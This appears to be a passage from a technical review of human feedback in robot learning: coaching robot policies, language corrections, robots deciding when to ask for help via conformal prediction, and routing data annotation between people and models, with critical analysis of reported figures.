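It is also uncertain how new the task was. After a long search, the company found two of its own recordings in which a robot closes an air fryer, and some related data from a public collection called DROID. These recordings look quite different from what the robot did in the test. Ai and colleagues concede that they can't firmly say which tasks are new in such a large dataset, and argue that recombining familiar pieces is the ability they want. Successfully coaching a robot to use an air fryer therefore doesn't guarantee success with an appliance unlike any in the data. All of these results come from the company that built the model and chose the tasks.

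### When models rewrite the lesson

Chen and Zhou (2026), in *WCM*, describe a robot with a wheeled base and one arm that cost under $2,000 to build. A model reasons in words about each step and passes it to a library of ready-made skills such as reaching and grasping. The model also predicts each step's outcome. If the actual outcome differs too much, it reconsiders or asks the user.

In teaching mode, a person tells the robot what to pay attention to, which object or part to use and when to go on to the next stage. The system records her guidance along with the scene, the model's reasoning, the action and its expected and actual outcomes. It does the same when the robot works alone. A group of stronger models then reviews these records, removes detours, corrects faulty reasoning and settles on a cleaner version by voting or consensus. The robot's reasoning model trains on that version with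 the penalty

L = L_auto + λ · L_teach,

where L_auto is the penalty on records of the robot working alone, L_teach is the penalty on taught records, and λ is at least 1. With λ = 3 (chosen for illustration), failing to reproduce a taught example costs three times as much as an equal failure on one of the robot's own.

The person's guidance therefore has more influence, but other models edit it before it affects the weights. Chen and Zhou don't describe any step where the teacher checks the edited version. In π0.7, by contrast, the coach's own commands are the training targets.

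In one task, the robot had to open a drawer and put a screwdriver in it. Before teaching, it succeeded less than 20% of the time. After teaching, but before training on the lesson changed its weights, it succeeded in 9 of 13 attempts (69%). This improvement presumably came from notes, since the system stores taught procedures in its memory. After training, the success rate was 82%.

The jump from under 20% to 69% is probably real, but the rise to 82% might not be. With 13 attempts, a measured rate of 69% is compatible with a true rate between about 40% and 90%. Chen and Zhou don't give the number of attempts behind the 82%, but it can't be 13, because 10 successes would be 77% and 11 would be 85%. The company Cyberbrain funded the work and owns the system.

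### What the coach has to know

A good coach needs to know roughly how much the robot can do on one command. "Make lunch" is too much, and spelling out every centimetre of movement wastes time unless the gripper is about to miss. She doesn't have to memorise a fixed list of phrases, because the policy can draw on similarities between instructions. YAY Robot's data for the bag-packing task alone contained 1,200 different ones. Plain names are still safer than indirect descriptions. π0.7 and its predecessors could all follow simple requests such as picking up a spoon, but the predecessors did much worse than π0.7 when Ai and colleagues asked for "the fruit on the largest plate".

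The experiments give little evidence of how well a newcomer would do. Hi Robot's human commander was an expert. The people who corrected YAY Robot had no background in computer science or robotics research, but they were among the operators who had recorded its demonstrations, so they had a good idea of what it could do.

Timing matters too, especially before a step that the robot can't undo. YAY Robot's coaches learned to tell the robot to adjust the scoop or the bag before it spilled nuts onto the table. When the commands are later used to train a high-level policy, the policy learns their timing as well. If the coach habitually says "close the air fryer" while the potato is still in the gripper, the policy will tend to say it too early too.

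When a coached run fails, the coach or the low-level policy may be at fault. The simplest check is to have someone who knows the robot well give the commands. If that person fails too, better coaching probably won't help, although even an expert finds some corrections hard to fit into one sentence.

A robot that does something sensible but unrequested may be following a habit from its training data. Ai and colleagues tested this by asking robots to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin, the reverse of their demonstrations, and the older models struggled. A coach can similarly check whether her words have any effect by asking for an unusual but harmless action.

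Bad coaching data is harder to notice because the coached runs can look fine. The problem appears only when the high-level policy takes over and skips a step, repeats one or moves on too soon. One likely cause is that the coach gave different commands in similar situations for no visible reason. Another is that she could see more than the robot. Someone standing beside the counter may notice that the basket hasn't clicked shut and tell the robot to push it again, but if the cameras don't show the gap, the policy can't learn when to give that command. Coaching from the robot's camera images would avoid this.

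## Choosing a correction and deciding when the robot should ask

Someone who watches a robot fail can take over the arm, coach the robot through the task or describe what went wrong. The kind of mistake determines which of these works. When nobody is watching, the robot has to detect that it needs help, preferably before it acts.

### Four kinds of failure

Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, tested two VLAs, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, on 90 tasks from LIBERO, a standard collection of simulated household tasks. Both models had trained on 40 other LIBERO tasks. The 90 test tasks use 74 different instructions. OpenVLA-OFT failed at least once on 73 of them and π0.5 on 60. An annotator sorted the instructions each model had failed on into four groups, and the proportions were nearly the same for both models.

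| Failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | What the policy lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Asked for the middle bowl in a row, it takes the one in the middle of the camera image | 47% | 50% | The right target |
| Perception failure | Asked for the milk, it takes a can | 25% | 22% | The right target |
| Execution misalignment | It reaches the right object, but its grasp is a few centimetres too shallow | 23% | 22% | The right size of movement |
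| Multi-step planning | It finishes the first part of the task and abandons the second | 5% | 7% | The rest of the plan |

Whether an error counts as a misunderstanding or a perception failure depends partly on the instruction's wording. When the robot takes the wrong object, the error is a misunderstanding if the instruction identified the object by its relative position ("the middle bowl"), and a perception failure if the instruction named it directly.

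The last column matters most when choosing a correction. If the robot reaches for the wrong bowl, reaching further won't help, but a coach can try a different name for the bowl, or give its position in the camera image if the policy accepts that. If the robot abandons the task halfway, she can give it the remaining steps one at a time, as Physical Intelligence's coaches did with π0.7. Both remedies depend on the policy following her words, and Kwon and colleagues cite evidence that VLAs trained on LIBERO often ignore the instruction. If rewording doesn't change the robot's movement, her remaining options are to take over control or provide new demonstrations.

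### Turning a sentence into a push

For execution misalignment, Kwon and colleagues built CorrectVLA, which leaves the policy's weights alone and adds a short push to its movements. A person watches one failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, converts it into four items:

- the dimension of movement, here vertical;
- the direction, down;
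- the size, "more", which stands for 50 to 80% of the largest step the robot's controller allows ("slightly" is 30 to 50% and "much" 80 to 100%);
- the time window, from 1 to 2 seconds after the start.

The model picks a number within the range for "more", such as 60%. During the window, software adds a downward push to the movement the policy outputs. The push grows from zero to 60% of the largest step, then shrinks back to zero by the end of the window. After that, the policy continues by itself. The person never has to estimate centimetres. Most tasks needed only one or two such clauses.

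The researchers wrote a one-sentence correction for each task and reused it on every failed attempt. This works only if the robot makes roughly the same mistake at roughly the same time. On the task of putting a bowl in the top drawer, the correction rescued 9 of 10 failed attempts. The recovery rate was lowest for closing the drawer, where the robot failed in a different way each time.

On the 40 tasks it had trained on, π0.5 failed 139 of 2,000 attempts, and a second attempt with the correction succeeded in 65 of those cases. On the unfamiliar tasks, a second attempt with the correction succeeded after 33 of 328 failures. Only 64 of the 328 came from instructions in the execution misalignment group, the failures the method was meant to fix, so it fixed about half of those. Kwon and colleagues didn't test how often a second attempt succeeds without a correction, so some of these successes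 may be due to chance.

They also tried the method on a real arm after moving its base, which put most objects outside the area covered in the policy's training. In each of two pick-and-place conditions with familiar objects, corrections raised successes from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30. With a new object, successes rose from 2 to 24. The original 10 successes came almost entirely from a single run of ten trials in which the object happened to lie in the familiar area. Elsewhere the robot missed nearly every grasp, so the correction fixed a consistent error. Each correction took 40 to 80 seconds to write and covered ten trials. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 out of 30 even with corrections, because the policy never got past the first step.

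One annotator labelled all the failures, and the researchers wrote the corrections themselves, so it is unknown how well other people would judge the size and timing of a correction. In simulation, the researchers wrote corrections only for tasks that the annotator had labelled as execution misalignment. Their claim that a push can't fix the other kinds of failure therefore rests on reasoning and on the two real tasks that stayed at zero.

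### A correction that does more harm than good

In one simulated task, the robot has to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. Without help, π0.5 succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts. The correction was "forward a little, down a little", applied for a fifth of a second. When Kwon and colleagues applied it to all 50 attempts, it turned 5 of the 9 failures into successes but caused 8 of the 41 successful attempts to fail.

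If p is the share of attempts that fail without the correction, then

change in success rate = p × (share of failures rescued) − (1 − p) × (share of successes broken).

Here the success rate changes by 0.18 × 5/9 − 0.82 × 8/41 = 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06, a loss of 6 percentage points, so the robot would succeed 38 times instead of 41. But if it used the same correction only to retry after a failure, it would succeed 46 times. The simulated results above, including the 65 rescues out of 139, count only retries. The trials on the real arm applied the correction every time, so their results already include any harm it did.

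At these rates of rescue and breakage, applying the correction every time would do more good than harm only if the robot failed more than about 26% of the time without it. If the robot fails less often, the correction is better saved for retries, provided that something detects the failure and someone can reset the scene.

### Can a model give the correction?

Kwon and colleagues showed GPT-5 mini the same videos of failures and asked it to write the same kind of correction. None of its corrections fixed a failure, even with up to ten attempts at each. The researchers conclude that the person contributes a sense of how large the error was and when it happened. They doubt that a stronger model alone would close the gap, citing tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot and appeared to understand the task, yet made errors in lift height, approach angle and timing. Still, a test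 of one small model with a simple prompt is weak evidence about what models can do.

Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, got much better results from a model by letting it practise. Their model doesn't choose the size of a push. It chooses the words to send to the VLA, whose weights stay fixed. Training has three stages:

1. A captioning model describes what the robot is doing throughout 50 videos per task, and a small model of images and text learns to produce similar descriptions as commands.
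2. GPT-5.4 rewrites a sequence of these commands in 16 ways. The robot tries them, and the small model trains on the version that raises the success rate most compared with simply repeating the original instruction.
3. Another part of the system learns to predict, from the first camera images, whether new commands will help. If it predicts that they won't, the VLA receives the original instruction.

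The search is necessary because a VLA may respond very differently to two sentences with the same meaning, so neither a person nor an untrained model can reliably guess which one will work. In 30 trials with a real robot sorting cubes into baskets, the trained model raised the success rate of a VLA called MolmoAct2 from 40% to 77%. In another demonstration, using π0.5, someone took a green cube out of its basket mid-task. The robot put the cube in the wrong basket when it had only the original instruction, whereas the trained model gave it a new command to put the cube back in the right one.

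GPT-5 mini had to read distances and times from a video, while Jeong and colleagues' model let the VLA control the movement and learned from many trial runs which words helped. Like a human coach, their model can only prompt movements the VLA has already learned. People still define the task and what counts as success, but the model now words the corrections.

### Making a correction last

CorrectVLA replays a sentence without learning from it, so each new task or change of scene needs a new sentence. *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) turns a few corrections into a reusable rule. When the robot is about to fail, a person takes over, shows a better movement and describes the reason, for instance "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A model that takes images and text as input then proposes a small program with a condition for applying the rule (the mug is close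 to the plate) and a penalty for breaking it (the mug's tilt). When the condition holds, the VLA generates several possible movements and the software picks the one with the lowest predicted penalty.

The description is useful because a takeover alone doesn't show whether the person was keeping the mug upright, avoiding the coffee machine or slowing down. The movement shows how much tilt was too much. Software sets the threshold at the lowest cost it finds just before any of the takeovers, while the rule's condition held, so that the rule would have triggered every time the person stepped in. One overcautious takeover can therefore make the rule trigger too often. The lesson is stored in the rule rather than in the VLA's weights. With five to eight corrections per task, the robot completed 61% of the task on average in real-world tests, against 35% for the next-best method.

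In *Talk-and-Tweak*, a method for training robots to handle bolts (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models*), software writes the words instead. A person nudges the arm with a hand controller. Using a fixed rule, the software adds up the movement over five time steps and writes a command such as "move right and forward" if the arm has moved more than a millimetre along an axis. One part of the policy trains on the nudges, and another learns to connect the commands with the adjustments. The person doesn't have to speak, but the commands give only the direction of the nudge, not the reason for it. If she only rotates the gripper, the software writes no command.

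After 101 minutes of training on the robot, the system succeeded every time on each of three bolt-handling tasks. It completed 12 operations in a row 50% of the time, which corresponds to about 94% success per operation if errors are independent. A short test can easily miss a small error rate that makes half of the long runs fail.

### What a remark reveals about preferences

Sometimes the robot does the task correctly, but not the way the user wants. If the user says "a bit slower", that preference probably applies to other movements too. To use it for those movements, the system has to turn the remark into a reward model.

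Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, first train a system on pairs of recorded movements, each with a remark that describes the difference, such as "move faster". The system represents every movement and every remark as a list of numbers, called a vector. The training penalty is

−log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A)),

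where φ_A and φ_B are the vectors of the two movements, ψ is the vector of the remark, and σ is the logistic function. The penalty is small when the remark's vector points from A towards B. At this stage nobody has said which movement is better.

When someone watches a single movement with vector φ and asks for a slower one, the system adds ψ to φ to get the vector of an imaginary slower movement. It labels this movement as preferred to the original, and the reward model trains on the label as if the person had compared two real movements.

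The system also uses what she didn't mention. She could have asked the robot to stay further from the pan, so the system treats speed as more important to her and records additional preferences for the slower movement over versions with other changes. One remark therefore produces several labels, though people may well mention the flaw they noticed last rather than the one that matters most. The words "a bit" probably have little effect, because training pushes the vectors of all remarks towards the same length.

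Ten people taught a robot arm to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan, once by typing remarks about single movements and once by choosing between pairs of movements. Their survey ratings were 23.9% higher on average for remarks. Each remark also took 11.3% less time than a comparison, despite the typing, because people watched one movement instead of two. Nine of the ten were satisfied with the time efficiency of remarks, and only one with that of comparisons. However, more people found comparisons convenient (eight) than remarks (six). The researchers had built the training remarks around speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon, so remarks about anything else might not have worked.

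### Combining words with pushes

A physical correction, such as a push, is precise but ambiguous. A driver who steers a partly automated car away from a traffic cone also leaves the centre of the lane, and a system that learns only from the steering may conclude that she wants to avoid the centre. In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues use what the driver says while steering to work out which change she meant.

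Their reward model gives a weight to each feature, such as distance from cones or position in the lane. A language model reads the remark, together with a description of what the steering changed, and estimates which features the person cares about, how their weights should change and how certain this is. For each feature,

change in weight = (s × d + m) / (c × s + 1),

where d is how much the push changed the feature and m is the change that the language model suggests. The value of s is high when the language model is unsure, and c is high when the remark doesn't concern the feature.

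To use illustrative numbers throughout, suppose that for distance from the cones, d is 1, m is 2 and c is 1. If the driver says "stay away from the cones", the language model is confident and s might be 0.1. The weight rises by (0.1 + 2) / 1.1, or about 1.9, almost entirely because of the words. If she only says "stay away!", s might be 9, and the weight rises by (9 + 2) / 10, or 1.1, mostly because of the push. The push changed lane position just as much, so d is also 1 there, but she didn't mention it, so c might be 100 and m zero. With s at 9, the weight for lane position changes by only 9 / 901, or about 0.01.

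Fifteen non-experts tested QuickLAP in a driving simulator with a real steering wheel. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 3.8 for understandability and 3.5 for collaboration, compared with 2.0 and 2.4 for learning from steering alone. Differences in ease of use and predictability were not statistically significant. The error in the learned weights was 0.46, about a fifth lower than the 0.58 for steering alone and 0.57 for words alone. The reduction was over 70% in simulations, where the remarks matched the system's features neatly. The human participants gave instructions such as "move to the right lane", which has no matching feature.

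Participants also made mistakes. One said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and combining the speech with the steering kept the robot from learning the wrong lesson. Another said "coin" instead of "cone", and the language model interpreted this correctly because the scene had a cone and no coin.

### How a robot can decide to ask

All of these corrections need someone to notice the problem. A robot that asks a question before acting can avoid some mistakes, but if it asks about everything, it saves the person little work. The confidence of the language model that plans the robot's actions isn't enough to decide when to ask, because such models are often confident when they are wrong.

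*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that uses past cases to decide how much confidence a robot needs to act without asking for help. A language model suggests four possible next actions, and software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each option, and KnowNo removes the improbable ones. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts; otherwise, it asks for help.

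The cut-off comes from a statistical technique called conformal prediction. People first collect calibration cases, which are example situations with the correct option marked. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means that the model did badly. Let N be the number of cases and ε the share of errors the user will accept. The threshold q is the kth smallest score, where

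k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

In a new situation, KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q.

This works because, if all the situations come from the same source, the new situation's score is equally likely to land at any of the N + 1 positions when ranked with the N calibration scores. The chance that it is among the k smallest is therefore k / (N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε, and whenever it is, the correct option passes the cut-off. The argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A worse model gets a looser cut-off, so more options pass and the robot asks more often.

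With 400 calibration cases and a 15% error allowance, k is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, rounded up to 341. Suppose the 341st smallest score is 0.72. The cut-off is then a probability of 0.28. Someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter. The model gives these invented probabilities:

| Option | Probability | Passes 0.28? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | Yes |
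| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.33 | Yes |
| Put the plastic bowl in the sink | 0.09 | No |
| Put the metal bowl in the sink | 0.06 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.04 | No |

Two options pass, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the plastic bowl had received 0.80, no other option could have passed and the robot would have acted immediately. The correct option passes in at least 341 / 401, or 85%, of such situations.

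This 85% is an average over all possible sets of 400 cases, so an unlucky set could give a lower rate. Ren and colleagues use a stricter threshold so that the rate is at least 85% for 99% of possible sets. With 400 cases, the threshold is roughly the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st. For tasks with several steps, they score each calibration case by its worst step so that the guarantee covers the whole plan.

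People contribute their judgement when they mark the correct options and when they answer the robot's questions. Marking 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. In an office kitchen, a robot using KnowNo chose correct plans 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but had to ask for help in 67% of cases. A simpler method that added up the model's probabilities needed help in 81% of cases to do equally well. Without help, the plans were right 62% of the time.

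### What the guarantee leaves out

In the same kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. KnowNo's guarantee covers only the choice of action, so a correct plan still counts as a success if the robot then drops the bowl. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly and that people answer the robot's questions accurately. If the object detector misses the metal bowl, the robot has no reason to ask about it.

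The assumption most likely to fail is that new situations come from the same source as the calibration cases. Suppose the robot moves from the office to a family home, where people use nicknames for things and own unusual containers. The correct option might now reach the cut-off of 0.28 in only 70% of situations, which would double the error rate from 15% to 30%. The method would not detect this. The robot might even ask fewer questions if the model is very confident about wrong options, because it acts without asking when only one option reaches the cut-off. Someone has to check its choices in the new home and collect new calibration cases there.

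Even without any such change, 85% is an average. If a fifth of the requests involve the microwave, the robot could meet its target while being right in only 45% of those cases and 95% of the others. Anyone using it near something dangerous should test those situations separately.

Jeong and colleagues use conformal prediction to decide when their model should leave the original instruction alone. The model intervenes only when the predicted benefit exceeds a threshold. They set this threshold using calibration cases in which the model's commands had made the robot less successful, so that the predicted benefit exceeds it in at most 10% of such cases. Among cases where intervening would do harm, the share in which the model intervened fell from 39% to 9% in simulation and from 61% to 2% on a real robot. Overall success in simulation rose only from 75% to 76%, partly because the model also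 did not intervene in some cases where it would have helped. The guarantee covers only the kinds of changes found in the calibration cases, which contained changed scenes and rephrased instructions.

### Handing work back and forth

A KnowNo robot can ask which action is right, but it can't suggest that the person do a step herself. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MICoBot, a system in which the person and the robot can both offer, request and refuse work at any time.

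MICoBot goes through the remaining steps of a task and compares the cost of giving each one to the robot or the person. The robot's cost is the time it expects to need, including time lost to failures, which the researchers estimated in simulation. The person's cost is

α × (time she would need) / (probability that she agrees),

where α reflects how much more her time is worth than the robot's. A language model estimates the probability from the tone of the conversation so far. Suppose she needs 20 seconds to open a package, α is 3 and the probability is 0.5. Her cost is then 120. If the robot can't open packages and would struggle for 300 seconds before giving up, MICoBot asks her to do it. But if her replies lower the probability to 0.15, her cost rises to 400, and by this formula the robot should take on a step it can't do. The numbers are invented, but they show why the estimate of her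 willingness matters. Her explicit requests, such as "you bring the scissors", override the calculation unless the robot is unable to carry them out.

In one trial, a participant wanted the robot to fetch the scissors and cut a package open. The robot offered to bring the scissors but said it couldn't do the cutting, and the participant agreed to do that part.

Eighteen people each worked with MICoBot and with a system in which a language model alone divided up the steps. MICoBot completed the whole task in 14 of 18 trials, and the other system in 5. People did 40% of the steps with MICoBot and 18% with the other system, so some of the improvement came from more human work. To check whether this explained the whole improvement, Yu and colleagues calculated what would happen if software assigned people the same share of steps at random. MICoBot did better than this, even though the calculation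 assumed that the robot never failed and people never refused.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of conversation, because the other system had a list of the robot's skills but no estimate of how well the robot performed them, and it kept assigning steps the robot couldn't do. A separate test with simulated people is more informative. Performance dropped sharply when only the person could start a conversation, since the robot couldn't ask for help, but it dropped only slightly when the robot alone could start one. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from letting the robot ask for help.

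MICoBot follows a fixed list of steps and can't work on the same step as a person at the same time. One participant noticed that the tissue paper in a gift box was squashed under a toy car, and offered to straighten it if the robot lifted the car. The robot asked for help with the lid instead. When the participant repeated the offer, the robot brought up the ribbons, and the participant gave in and put the lid on.

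## Dividing annotation between people and a model

Annotation software can decide whether a model, a person or both will label each item in a dataset, much as a robot can decide when to ask for help. This is called routing. It saves money because most items are easy enough for a model to label alone. The main risk is that the model mislabels an item that seemed easy and nobody checks it.

### From definitions to release

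The work usually goes in this order:

1. Write the label definitions, with examples of borderline cases.
2. Pilot them. Several people label the same few hundred items without seeing a model's answers. If they often disagree, the definitions need work. The model then labels the same items.
3. Choose who labels first: a person, the model, or both separately.
4. Set the routing rule. The pilot shows how often the model is wrong at each level of confidence, and so where to put the cut-off.
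5. Adjudicate disagreements, and rewrite any definition that keeps causing them.
6. Release the labels after checking a random sample, including labels that no person has looked at. Store who or what gave each label.

TikTok's system for labelling short videos shows why the early steps matter. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system labels about 200,000 videos a day for problems such as clickbait and sexually suggestive content. The rules for one problem can run to tens of thousands of words, and a model given all of them at once overlooked details. The researchers therefore split the rules on sexually suggestive content into 17 questions and counted a video as a violation if the answer to any of them was yes. The share of violating videos the model found rose from 22% to 48%, and adding 96 examples chosen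 by experts raised it to 65%.

Splitting the rules into separate questions gives the system more chances to flag a harmless video. If each of 17 questions wrongly gets a yes for 1% of harmless videos, and these errors are independent, the system flags 16% of harmless videos.

The pilot also needs the same mix of items as the real work. TikTok's most capable single labeller is an agent, a model that can look up examples, reread a longer version of a rule and zoom in on part of a frame. In a test with roughly equal numbers of violating and harmless videos, it found 67.5% of the violations and wrongly flagged 8.6% of the harmless videos, so 88% of its flags were correct. But only about 10% of the company's training videos are violations. Among 1,000 videos with that mix, the agent would flag about 68 violations and about 77 harmless videos, so more than half its flags would be wrong.

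### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Human work | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model proposes and a person verifies | A quick check of every item | Plausible errors, and anything the model failed to propose |
| The model keeps confident items and passes on the rest | A full label for the rest | Confident errors |
| A person and the model label independently, and a second person settles disputes | At least one full label per item | Errors that the person and the model share |
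| People label a little and smaller models spread it | A full label for a small share | Kinds of item that people never labelled |

Verifying is usually faster than labelling from nothing, but it exposes the checker to anchoring, the pull of a suggested answer.

TikTok uses two of these arrangements. For problems with clear rules, such as clickbait, one person used to label each video, but now the model labels it first. Software accepts the label if the model's predicted probability of a violation is above an upper threshold or below a lower one. Otherwise a person labels the video too, and if the person and the model disagree, a second person casts the deciding vote.

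For more subjective problems, such as sexually suggestive content, two people used to label each video independently, and a third settled disagreements. The model has replaced one of the first two people.

To set the thresholds, the researchers tried many pairs of values. They looked for the pair that let the model label the most videos while overall quality stayed at least as high as with people alone. They measured quality by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct (precision, P) with the share of violations found (recall, R):

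F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

People scored 0.73 on sexually suggestive content, a low standard for the model to match. In theory, the model could label 38.2% of the videos at that standard. After deployment, human labour fell by 27% for this problem, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotion. In a separate comparison, TikTok's best combination of models scored 0.81 on sexually suggestive content. The scores of 0.73 and 0.81 probably come from different test videos, because if the models had beaten people on the same videos, they could label all of them without lowering quality.

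The financial savings also look too high. Chen and colleagues estimate that a label from TikTok's own models costs 6.8% as much as a human label, and one from a commercial model 34 to 51%. For sexually suggestive content, they put the saving at 25% with TikTok's models and 13 to 18% with commercial ones. These figures equal 27% × (1 − the model's relative cost), which counts the model's cost only for videos where its label is kept. But the model has to process every video before the software can decide which labels to keep. Including that cost cuts the saving to about 20% with TikTok's models. A commercial model would cost at least 34% of the original budget and save only 27% of it in human labeling, unless something cheaper sorted the videos first.

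Confidence thresholds can't catch errors caused by information the model never received. TikTok's model gets 16 still frames per video and no sound, so it can miss a fast movement between frames or a problem in the soundtrack and still give its label a high confidence score. Chen and colleagues consider such cases rare. Quality staff recheck a random sample of the model's accepted labels, at the same rate as they recheck human labels.

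As with KnowNo's 85%, a good average can hide poor results in one group. The agent wrongly flagged 13.2% of harmless videos in the language group where it did worst. Its labels help train the smaller models that moderate the platform rather than removing videos directly, so those models can learn mistakes that the agent repeats.

### Why the second labeller is a person

Chen and colleagues decided against using a second model to settle disputes, although it would save more labour. A second or third model often gives the same label as the first, so a majority vote among them adds little.

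If two labellers are each right on 90% of items and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of items. If they make their errors on the same items, both are wrong on 10%. With 10,000 yes-or-no items, comparing their labels would miss 100 errors in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

The labellers disagree on 18% of items if their errors are independent and on none if their errors coincide, so a low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that the labels are good. Someone has to check a sample of the labels on which they agree.

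Chen and colleagues don't report how often their models make the same error, and some of their results favour using two models. On sexually suggestive content, a classifier trained on human labels scored 0.62 and the agent scored 0.77. When the agent relabelled only the videos that the classifier had labelled with low confidence, the combination scored 0.81. The benefit of combining labellers depends on how different their mistakes are, and two different kinds of model may differ enough to help.

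*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) relies on such differences. The task was to copy names, addresses and consultation hours from French medical directories printed between 1887 and 1906. Two models from different companies transcribe each field independently. Software accepts answers that match, and a person decides the rest. A second team of two other models and a person does the same work, and a final reviewer settles any disagreements between the teams.

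Yi tested this on one page with 380 fields. The models' word error rates ranged from 4.4% to 14.1%. After people made their decisions, the two teams' rates were 3.0% and 0.8%, and the final review lowered the rate to 0.3%. People corrected 70 fields in one team and 100 in the other, and the reviewer corrected 16, for a total of 186 corrections, about half the number of fields on the page.

Two of the 380 fields were wrong. If errors were independent, the chance that both models in a team were wrong would be at most the product of their error rates, which for the first team is 0.087 × 0.044, or about 0.4%. Multiplying the results for both teams gives an error in at most about 1 field in 27,000, far below the actual rate. In one of the wrong fields, a hyphen at a line break looked like a faded letter, and three of the four models read the name "Taibout" as "Taitbout". So did the person who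 settled the remaining disagreement. Using models from different companies didn't prevent this error because the models and the person were all reading the same bad print.

For a larger dataset of 13,595 fields, Yi reports that the models agreed on over 85% after filtering removed 150 of 210 columns, partly because the models disagreed on them too often. Before filtering, the two pairs agreed on 80% and 75% of fields. A check of 60 accepted fields found no errors, but a sample that small could miss an error rate of up to about 5%.

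### Spreading a few human labels

People can also label a small share of the items and leave the rest to models trained on those labels. The difficulty is choosing which items people should label.

*CrowdAgent* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which one model assigns each round of labelling. A large language model first labels everything cheaply. Small models then train on the labels that look most reliable and relabel the data. People label 5% of the items at a time, a varied selection from those with the lowest confidence. The system combines all the labels and stops working on an item once the calculated confidence in its label reaches 99%.

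In one test, the system sorted 3,585 posts about disasters into four categories. Accuracy rose from 76.9% to 89.4% over 11 rounds, at a cost of $12.43. People did the labeling in three of those rounds, which covered 15% of the posts, cost $8.10 and accounted for 8.5 of the 12.5 percentage points gained. A simpler method, which sent people the 15% of posts that a model was least certain about, reached 88.2%.

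Qin and colleagues used the dataset's stored correct answers as human labels, so all the remaining errors were in labels from models. By the end, every post had a human label or had passed the 99% threshold, but about one in eight of the labels accepted from models was wrong.

The likely cause is again shared errors. CrowdAgent updates its confidence with Bayes' rule, treating each new label as separate evidence. Take a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely at first and labellers who are right 80% of the time. One label gives 80% confidence. After four matching labels, the calculated confidence is

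0.8⁴ / (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴) = 99.6%.

But if all four answers come from one model asked the same question in different words, they may repeat the same mistake, and the true confidence could still be close to 80%.

Small models can nevertheless learn a lot from a few good labels. When the system classified 726 medical records for Covid-19, human labels for 36 of them raised accuracy only from 65.6% to 67.6%. Training a small text model on the updated labels then raised accuracy to 92.7%, and further rounds brought it to 98.2%.

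On a different task with 4,000 items, Qin and colleagues report a cost of $11.77, compared with $53.07 for people alone, a saving of 78%. This excludes the cost of 500 items with known answers that the system uses to assess its labellers. At the same price of 1.5 cents per label, these would add $7.50 and reduce the saving to 64%.

The accuracy of the final labels can depend heavily on who reviews the difficult items. In *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2025) had three small models vote on whether posts were toxic and sent the posts they disagreed on to a reviewer. The final labels were 77.6% correct when the reviewer was GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and 88.3% correct when the reviewers were people. GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about one cent per 1,000 posts, but Lu and colleagues don't report the cost of the human reviewers. Most of the 12% of labels that were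 still wrong with human reviewers were presumably for posts on which the small models agreed, since those posts were never reviewed.

People can also write rules instead of labelling items. In DALL, a system that Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built for labelling text, a user groups phrases by meaning and combines the groups. For example, "agree with" and "back up" express support, and a negation followed by support means "against". The software then chooses texts for her to review:

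- texts to which no rule applies;
- texts on which her rules conflict;
- texts for which a model gives its two likeliest labels nearly equal probabilities, such as 0.48 and 0.45.

A language model suggests labels for these texts, more phrases for the annotator's groups, and new rules. The rules record her judgement, and she can read, edit and reuse them. In a study with 36 participants, people using DALL labelled 370 restaurant reviews about as accurately as people labelling by hand. On 10,000 posts, they reached 85% accuracy sooner than people using the other tools, and those who kept their rules from the restaurant reviews had a head start. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such rules don't handle implied meanings well, or points spread over several sentences. The review list won't reliably reveal these failures, because a sarcastic "I totally agree with him" can match a rule perfectly.

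### From drawing outlines to checking them

Meta's *Segment Anything* (2023) describes how annotators' work changed as a model got better at outlining objects in photographs. At first, annotators clicked on an object and corrected the outline that the model drew. As Meta retrained the model on their work, the time per outline fell from 34 to 14 seconds. Then the model filled in the outlines it was confident about, and people added the objects it had missed. These were harder to outline, so the time per outline rose back to 34 seconds. In the last stage the model worked alone, producing more than 99% of the 1.1 billion outlines that Meta released.

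To check the quality of the model's outlines, professional annotators corrected those in 500 images. For 94% of the outlines, the original and corrected versions overlapped by more than 90%. Because the annotators started from the model's outlines, this result may somewhat overstate the model's accuracy.

In 2024, Meta had one group of people correct outlines in video and another judge whether the result was satisfactory. Help from the model cut the correction time from 37.8 to 4.5 seconds per frame.

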